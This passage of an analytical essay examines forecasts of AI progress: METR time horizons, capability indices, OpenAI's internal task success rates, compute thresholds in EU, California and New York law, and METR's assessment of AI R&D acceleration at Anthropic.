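The most influential inputs are β and v. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. If effective compute keeps growing at his starting rate of 13-fold a year (fivefold from algorithms times 2.6-fold from computing), going from 50% to 99% automation takes 2.7 years when 1/v is 1.5 and 7.5 years when it is 4.2.

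A capability index still affects the result, because researchers need one to measure how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated yearly gains from fourfold to 20-fold, depending on which of three model families they used. With 1/v in the middle of Kwa's range, the same step takes 5.6 years at the fourfold rate and 3.3 years at the 20-fold rate.

The November evidence is hard to fit into this model. If α is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, doubling the effective staff raises research output by only 15%. A 1.7-fold rise would need 14 times the effective staff, which means AI would be doing 93% of the work. Kwa had assumed 25% to 50% for January. Either automation has spread much faster than he expected, labour matters more than he assumed, or the 1.7-fold figure is too high. Lifland and colleagues also stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of all progress is a much bigger change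 than making staff 1.7 times as productive.

### Changing one input at a time

The table below shows how much each choice changes the forecast when the latest time horizon is the starting point. The base case starts in November 2026 with a horizon of 5.4 hours at 80% success, one-fifth of METR's 27-hour horizon at 50% success. It sets the required horizon at a working year of 2,000 hours, as Kokotajlo did in April, and assumes a constant doubling time of 3.6 months. Each later row changes one input.

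| Input changed | New value | Date | Change from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base case | June 2029 | – |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | February 2030 | 8 months later |
| Doubling time | 7 months | November 2031 | 29 months later |
| Required horizon | 1.5 months | July 2028 | 11 months earlier |
| Required horizon | 3 years | December 2029 | 6 months later |
| Required horizon | 10 years | June 2030 | 12 months later |
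| Success rate | 50% | October 2028 | 8 months earlier |
| Curve shape | Each doubling 10% shorter | August 2028 | 9 months earlier |
| Curve shape | Each doubling 10% longer | August 2030 | 14 months later |

Assuming a seven-month doubling time has the largest effect on the forecast, but recent progress has been much faster than that. Among the assumptions that forecasters still defend, the required horizon and the shape of the curve matter most, and METR's data provide little evidence about either.

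These effects interact. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, raising the required time horizon from one year to ten delays the forecast date by four months, instead of 12 with a constant doubling time, and every finite target is reached by November 2029. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a 33-fold difference in 80% horizons between an extrapolation of METR's trend and OpenAI's internal tasks. If the gap to company work is that large, allowing for it could add about 18 months with a constant doubling time.

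None of these rows includes further acceleration from AI research. If AI progress were 50% faster from November 2027, the base-case date would move six months earlier, to December 2028.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, have checked its numerical predictions against later progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had raised the figure to about 75% by July 2026, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included. However, the speed-up they inferred from METR's November report was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings are compatible because average progress since 2025 can be behind the scenario even if the current pace is ahead of it.

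Forecasts of benchmark scores have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that overshooting gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their views, and finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But two people who expect the same scores can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

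Over a longer period, most forecasts were too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

### Scoring Cotra's forecast

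Cotra's January forecast seems easier to score because it concerns a single number, the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. But Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which ran from near her starting point in January to well above her 80th percentile.

In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative, based on both the 12-hour figure and Opus 4.6's results on the longest software tasks in METR's suite. METR estimated that 19 of the tasks would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time and four reliably. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of it, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

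The 27-hour horizon from METR's November suite is close to her January median, but the result might have been much higher on the older suite. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, three doublings at 3.6 months each would give a horizon of 96 hours by the end of December, far above her January range and close to her March guess. Nobody can check this, because METR considers the older suite unreliable above 16 hours.

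An hour may not represent the same level of capability on both suites. If the best horizon on the new suite also doubled every 3.6 months between February and November, it would have been just under five hours in February, compared with 12 hours on the old suite. Converted at that ratio, Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours becomes six to 16 hours on the new tasks, and the 27-hour result is well above that range. Running Opus 4.6 on both suites would test this conversion.

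Scores would also differ for other kinds of software work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite, and a third to a half as long on typical tasks inside AI companies. Applied to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, those ratios give 240 hours for the easily checked tasks and four to six hours for the company tasks. The first figure is six times Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year, and the second is far below her 20th.

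## Index estimates compared with work inside AI companies

Redwood Research's ratios for company tasks are one group's estimates. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published their own figures on the work their staff give to AI agents. The writer Ramez Naam made the main comparison of those figures with an index, starting from the ECI. The ECI has no unit of time, so he first needed a way to convert its scores into hours.

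### Turning a capability score into hours

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides a conversion. Ho and colleagues took the systems for which METR had published a time horizon and picked about 60% of them at random. They fitted a straight line relating each system's capability on their scale (C) to the logarithm of its horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The line predicted METR horizons well for the remaining systems (R² = 0.85). Most single benchmarks did worse. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten systems had both a FrontierMath score and a METR horizon.

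A high R² is easier to get here than it may seem, because newer systems have both higher capability scores and longer horizons. The two would correlate even if they had little else in common. The measurement artefact that Lewis suspects in both would also raise the correlation.

The conversion is less accurate for individual systems. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of 181 minutes, while METR measured 137, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 37 minutes, while METR measured 59. The error for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is proportionally larger, and equals about two and a half months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

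### The 17-week projection

Ho and colleagues projected that frontier capability would reach about 4.4 by October 2028, three years after they wrote. They converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

At a capability of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,920 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks of 168 hours or 48 work weeks of 40 hours. The two counts differ by a factor of 4.2, or about two doublings.

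The interval suggests that the projection is in calendar weeks. Starting from GPT-5's 2.65, three years at the low and high ends of the estimated yearly gain (0.45 and 0.67 units) give horizons of 440 and 5,020 hours, or 2.6 and 30 calendar weeks. The projection is therefore for tasks that would take a person about 2,860 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. If it were in working weeks, the tasks would take only 680 hours, or about four months.

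The central estimate of 17 weeks is harder to reproduce. Three years at the central rate of 0.55 units would take GPT-5's capability to 4.3, which converts to eight calendar weeks. Reaching 17 weeks requires a capability of 4.5, so a small difference of 0.2 units roughly doubles the horizon. The main text also gives a doubling time of about five months, but a footnote calculates four, a difference of nearly two doublings over three years.

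METR's newer data give a similar result. If the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 2,260 hours by October 2028, compared with about 260 hours if it doubled every seven months.

The published interval seems to reflect uncertainty about the pace of progress but not about the conversion from capability to time horizon. If the slope of that conversion were 10% lower and GPT-5's converted horizon stayed the same, the horizon at a capability of 4.4 would fall from 1,920 hours to about 1,010. The data could not rule out such an error for horizons that long, because the longest horizon METR had measured by then was GPT-5's, at just over two hours.

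### How OpenAI measures its researchers' tasks

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI groups the tasks that researchers give to coding agents by how long a person would probably take, and uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This may favour the agents, because AI tends to do best at work that is easy to check.

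Over the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group that agents completed successfully. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave success rates for agents working without human intervention, which is closer to what METR measures.

The first two rows below show those rates, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows come from drawing a success curve of the type METR uses through the rates, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

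| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon for October is fairly reliable because it falls within the range of the data. The 80% horizon is far below that range, so it depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If agents had done worse in October, completing 30% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16.

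The two horizons also suggest very different rates of progress. Between March and October, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would double it in 19 months. On METR's tasks, the two have grown at almost the same rate. Reliability may be improving more slowly inside OpenAI, but four rounded percentages are weak evidence for that.

Changes in what researchers delegate make the trend harder to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that success rates may have risen because the models improved or because researchers got better at choosing what to hand over. But OpenAI observed in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, and if those were also harder for their length, the success rates would understate the agents' progress.

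### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, Naam compared the companies' figures with horizons inferred from the ECI, at 80% success. For matching models, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long as those same figures.

Naam also compared the companies' internal horizons with that of the frontier as a whole. ECI scores implied a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by its October success rates.

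Google DeepMind reports similar evidence. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

The table converts each ratio for OpenAI into months, assuming that horizons on benchmarks and on company work both double every 3.6 months. The last row uses METR's November result instead of the ECI conversion and takes the 80% horizon to be one-fifth of 27 hours.

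| Horizon compared with OpenAI's 80% figure | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the ECI, matching models | 33 | 18 months |
| Inferred from the ECI, whole frontier | 133 | 25 months |
| METR's November result | 27 | 17 months |

The ratio of 133 therefore probably overstates the gap, and the ratio of 33 is better supported, because METR's own measurements two months later give a ratio much lower than 133.

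If company work improves more slowly than benchmark scores, the lag between them will grow. Naam found that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicted. If the internal horizon doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, a 33-fold gap would take three years to close, and the benchmark horizon would have risen further by then.

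### What could explain the gap

Naam's essay responds to the objections that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks may be impossible. The comparison also has problems with the mix of tasks, how researchers select them, and whose hours they use to measure task length.

An average over all of OpenAI's work could rise or fall substantially as the mix of tasks changed, even if the agents stayed the same, because success varies so much between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If the two kinds of task were equally long, and success fell with length as it does on METR's tasks, the horizon for monitoring would be about 16 times the horizon for writing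 that code.

The objection that the conversion extrapolates beyond its data applies more strongly to the frontier comparison than to the comparison between matching models. The 26.7-hour horizon is about 12 times as long as the longest horizon METR had measured when Ho and colleagues fitted their line. Later measurements were imprecise, as Cotra pointed out in March. But using METR's November result instead of the conversion still leaves a 27-fold gap, so conversion error alone cannot explain the gap.

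Researchers at AI companies may give agents a task because it is hard, for example after failing to fix a bug themselves. Such tasks would lower the agents' success rate compared with a benchmark of ordinary work of the same length. Researchers may also avoid delegating tasks that they expect an agent to fail, which would raise the rate. Nobody can tell from the success rates alone which effect is larger.

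Impossible tasks would especially distort the 80% horizon. If a fifth of OpenAI's October tasks in each group were impossible or too badly specified to complete, removing them would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes and the 50% horizon from 2.2 to 4.1 hours.

The gap in minutes may also exaggerate the gap in ability. Naam's internal horizons fall between two and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a small improvement in ability could raise its 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30. The horizon inferred from the ECI would then be 13 times as long, a gap of just over 13 months.

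The largest adjustment may be for how well the human knows the code. METR's human times come from newcomers to the code. In a small test by Kwa and colleagues, newcomers took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, its 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would equal 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale. METR's 27 hours is near the middle of that range, so this difference alone could explain the gap at 50% success.

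### What Anthropic's figures add

Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, so the suggestion that it is far ahead is difficult to test. It has instead estimated the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

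This shows a rapid change in how Anthropic works, but it cannot be converted into a time horizon because Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so a large share could come from a few long tasks or many short ones. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Naam argues that Anthropic should publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

### Moving the date for month-long tasks

A forecaster could use the company data directly instead of correcting a benchmark forecast. The table shows when each horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month. The rows for OpenAI start in mid-October 2026 and use the horizons implied by its success rates.

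| Type of work | Success rate | Current horizon | Doubling time | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | 50% | 27 hours | 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| OpenAI's tasks | 50% | 2.2 hours | 3.6 months | August 2028 |
| OpenAI's tasks | 50% | 2.2 hours | 5 months | May 2029 |
| METR's tasks | 80% | 5.4 hours | 3.6 months | May 2028 |
| OpenAI's tasks | 80% | 16 minutes | 3.6 months | July 2029 |
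| OpenAI's tasks | 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

The 2041 date shows how much a forecast can depend on a poorly measured rate. The dates at 50% success are more useful because they require less extrapolation from the observed success rates. For month-long tasks at OpenAI, they are about 12 to 20 months later than the dates from METR's trend.

If the gap exists because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, METR's date could be right for a month of work by a newcomer but too early for a month of work by an experienced employee. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the gap between the two 50% horizons equals 13 months of progress, which is within the 8 to 15 months implied by the contractors' times.

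## Capability and compute thresholds in laws and company safety policies

When lawmakers and companies write measures used in forecasts into rules, an error in those measures can decide whether a developer has to test a model, publish a report or add safeguards. The main laws rely on training compute, while company policies rely more on indices and on tests of particular abilities.

### Compute triggers in three laws

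The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

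California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, it applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ figure. The bill New York's legislators passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost exceeded $5 million. Lawmakers then amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

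| Law | Trigger | What counts | A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | Above the line |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Below the line |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Modelled on California's law | Below the line |

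How a law counts compute can matter as much as the threshold it sets. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁴ to generate text for it to learn from. The EU counts both, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above its threshold of 10²⁵. A rule with the same threshold that ignored synthetic data would not cover the model.

Some bills set thresholds by spending instead of compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. As computing gets cheaper, larger training runs fall below a fixed spending threshold.

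### Frontier models below the American line

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many used considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that these totals include reinforcement learning and other later training.

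Most of the year's Claude models are therefore not frontier models under the California and New York laws. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold, and the word "most" suggests that it has. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. In that case, the company's general duties would continue, but California's law would require a transparency report only for the models above the threshold.

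The larger gap is that a new company could reach the frontier without ever coming under SB 53. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports his view that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations. Today's leading companies cannot leave the law's scope by training more efficiently, because it covers anyone who has ever trained a large enough model.

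Kaplan's statement matters less for the EU's trigger, which is a tenth of the American figure. He did not disclose how many Claude models, if any, fell below the EU's trigger. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers should be 10²⁵.

That change would help only temporarily. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold cut would take about 15 months. It would take 25 months at a threefold rate and just over nine at a 20-fold rate. Legislators would need to lower the threshold again within a year or two to keep covering models of the same ability.

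backslashN worries more about international agreements, some of which would slow AI by monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier training needs less compute, smaller clusters matter and secret projects become easier. Nesov's answer is that it depends on where the dangerous abilities appear. He guesses that Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could reproduce it with 10²⁶, which would still require a large cluster.

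### The case for compute triggers

The main advantage of compute thresholds is that developers can estimate how much compute they will use before training begins, whereas an index score requires a model to test. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind policy staff, adds that auditors can check the compute figure afterwards and compare it across companies. A threshold also needs less accuracy than a forecast, because it only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look.

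California's law uses much the same criteria. The California Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that it will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute largely meets the first two criteria. Kaplan's disclosure raises doubts about the third, since he finds that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations but now thinks that several used fewer than 10²⁶, which would mean his estimate for those models was at least three times too high.

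### The case against them

A compute threshold counts all training operations equally, although some add far more capability than others. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same base model with extra training in reasoning. That extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, partly because o1 was allowed to reason for longer when answering. A 10% increase in total compute would rarely push a model over a legal threshold, so a threshold would most likely have classed the two models together.

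Distillation creates a second problem, because a small model can learn from a large one whose training compute was counted in another developer's total or in an earlier total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. Synthetic data creates a similar problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating training text with the stronger GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Epoch AI also points to reward models, which score a system's answers during reinforcement learning. Building and running them takes a lot of compute that the rules generally don't count.

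Finally, a model's total training compute doesn't reflect the performance gains that tools, better agent software and larger test budgets bring after release.

These objections weaken the case for using compute to measure capability more than the case for using it as a first filter. Epoch AI still expected frontier abilities to appear among the models with the most compute. But Kaplan's statement shows that a threshold can fail even as a filter if it is set above the compute of some record-setting models.

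### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Companies tried to account for better algorithms by basing their testing thresholds on effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new safety tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The 2024 version called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

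Effective compute takes seven months to grow fourfold at the 10.7-fold annual rate that Epoch AI's figures imply, and 13 months at the 3.6-fold rate that Cotra assumed in 2020. A company that underestimates how fast its algorithms are improving will therefore test too late. Suppose physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and the company assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows fourfold a year, the low end of the estimates by Ho and colleagues. It would schedule its next test after just over six months. If efficiency actually grew 20-fold a year, effective compute would have risen about ninefold by then.

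The time limits in Anthropic's policy protected against this error, since they did not depend on any estimate of efficiency.

Anthropic also used effective compute in its threshold for dangerous acceleration. The 2025 version set the threshold at two years of average 2018–2024 progress in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year on average over that period, so the threshold was 35², or roughly a thousandfold. At Epoch AI's growth rate, a thousandfold increase takes almost three years, so reaching it in one year would mean nearly tripling the pace of progress rather than doubling it.

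### An internal capability index

With Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic began looking instead for acceleration in a capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the method, says Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's statistical approach and added its own benchmarks. The resulting index, AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Anthropic fits a line with one bend to its record-setting models and divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it.

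Unlike a score, a ratio of slopes does not depend on the scale's arbitrary unit, but it still assumes that equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. The distortion that Lewis suspects in the ECI could therefore also make progress on AECI appear to accelerate when it has not.

A single model can also change the apparent trend. Anthropic's trend line for its earlier models rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, putting it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the line. It did not affect the slope ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not set a record.

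AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's ECI scores, even for the same model. The spacing of a fitted scale depends on its benchmarks, and most of Anthropic's are absent from the public index. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so small errors in those results can shift the scores of a whole group of models. The table puts 机器之心's list of AECI scores beside the ECI scores given earlier.

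| Model | ECI | AECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 169.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 174.6 | 10.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 179.4 | 5.4 |

No fixed correction converts one column into the other. On the ECI, nearly all the progress between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 came with the last release, while on the AECI the two releases contributed equally. Epoch AI's change of statistical method in November may explain part of the mismatch. Testing conditions also differ, because Anthropic uses its best internal settings for Claude and public settings for OpenAI's models, which may widen Claude's lead.

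A rule that set a threshold of "180 on the capability index" would therefore need to name the index. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model, which scored 186.3 on the AECI in November, would already have passed the threshold. Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the ECI, would be six points below it, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR investigate how close the company was to doubling its pace of model improvement, a threshold in its policy. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free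 tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. This judgement draws on all the evidence METR saw. The narrower statistical estimate from AECI is the 1.9-fold speed-up behind the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues. Besides the assumptions about question difficulty, which can move it between 1.1 and 2.9, it depends on which models are included:

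- Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.
- Leaving out recent internal models seems to lower it to about 1.7, the figure that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes from an earlier Anthropic report.

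The ratio also depends on the baseline period. Growth in Epoch AI's public index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024. If Anthropic's progress sped up by the same amount then, and METR had compared the current pace with the pace before that date, the ratio would have been about 3.6 instead of 1.9.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

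Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The most detailed public argument is therefore the one based on AECI, although that was not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

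### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The 95% interval for the AECI estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show whether progress has doubled. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% to 55% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2.

A report's wording can hide how close an estimate is to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded 2, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

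METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in its May review of the February report, objecting that Anthropic had based its conclusion partly on a staff survey whose small sample and coarse questions provided little evidence about overall risk.

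A policy also has to specify which measure must double. Anthropic reported in the summer that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note on METR's website, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies just over a twofold uplift for an individual researcher. The effect on progress is even smaller, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up labour fourfold would speed up progress only 1.75-fold. A company could therefore report an eightfold change in one measure and still be below a twofold threshold for another.

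### From a rate to a threshold date

Uncertainty about the rate also affects fixed thresholds. The table starts from the unreleased model that scored 186.3 on AECI in November 2026 and uses 15 points a year as the old pace. The two thresholds, 200 and 230, are illustrations that no company has adopted.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | AECI points a year | Date for 200 | Date for 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
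| No acceleration | 15 | October 2027 | October 2029 |
| 1.3 times | 19.5 | July 2027 | February 2029 |
| 1.9 times | 28.5 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| 3 times | 45 | March 2027 | November 2027 |

The date moves by less than five months for the near threshold and by 15 months for the distant one, depending on whether METR's lower or upper rate is used. A company could prepare for the whole of the shorter range, but with the longer one it would have to choose between quite different plans.

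The forecast date also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Fable 5.2 is 6.9 points behind the internal model, so at the 1.9-fold pace, a regulator who saw only public systems would expect each threshold to be crossed almost three months too late. Anthropic's internal models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, which is 42 points a year if the trend holds. That is close to METR's upper rate, but it is based on three models over three months.

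### Thresholds based on what a system can do

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define most of their thresholds by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon. To test for this ability, evaluators can ask two groups of novices to carry out a simulated sequence of steps, one group with the model and one without, and measure how much more often the group with the model succeeds.

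OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. "Critical" covers much greater dangers, such as enabling an expert to develop a new threat. Google DeepMind's framework lists "critical capability levels" for fields such as cyberattacks, weapons and AI research.

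Thresholds based on a specific dangerous ability do not require anyone to decide what 200 points on an index means. A model that helps novices make a weapon is dangerous whether or not its average score is high, and a strong mathematics result cannot offset or hide a weak biology one. The drawbacks are that trials with people are slow and that deciding what counts as "meaningful" help requires judgement. Forecasting is also harder, because forecasters cannot use a trend in the ECI or the time horizon to date such a threshold until somebody works out where on that scale the ability appears. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, points out that commitments to act when a model reaches a dangerous level depend on accurate tests of whether it has.

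For AI research, these companies again set thresholds as rates of progress, and the thresholds differ widely. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. OpenAI's critical level for self-improvement includes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If every company were moving at METR's 1.9-fold estimate and the ECI's earlier speed-up applied to all of them, Google DeepMind would be moving at about 3.6 times the 2020–2024 pace, well above a doubling. Anthropic would be roughly at its threshold, and OpenAI would be less than halfway to the fivefold level. Google DeepMind's threshold also requires AI to have caused the increase, which the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 does not establish.

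### Designs that tolerate error

A company can act before a model reaches the dangerous level. The gap it needs depends on two things:

safety margin = measurement error + fastest plausible rate × time between tests

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extended about 3.3 points either way. If AECI scores are equally uncertain and progress could be as fast as 45 points a year, a company that tests every six months needs a margin of almost 26 points. Testing every two months reduces the margin to 11 points, while halving the measurement error would remove less than two points, so frequent retesting helps much more than greater precision. If progress is actually 28.5 points a year, an 11-point margin brings in the safeguards four and a half months early, and a 26-point margin brings them in 11 months early.

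Using several measures helps if the rule combines them sensibly. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three tests | 0.8% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 10% | 3% |
| All three | 49% | 0.1% |

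Requiring all three tests to agree catches fewer dangerous models than using one test alone. Real tests also share errors. METR's time horizon is part of the ECI, and both favour work that a computer can check, so a rule that combined them would gain less than the table suggests. Training compute, a capability index and a trial with novices are more likely to fail for different reasons.

A threshold also needs to specify the version of the index. GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55 when Artificial Analysis revised its index, so a threshold of 58 would have covered it in April but not in June. Freezing the version prevents this, but a frozen set of benchmarks eventually saturates. A rule could instead name a reference model and cover any system that scores at least as high on the current version. Revisions change the order of two models less than they change their scores, so this rule would be more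 stable, as long as evaluators can still run the reference model.

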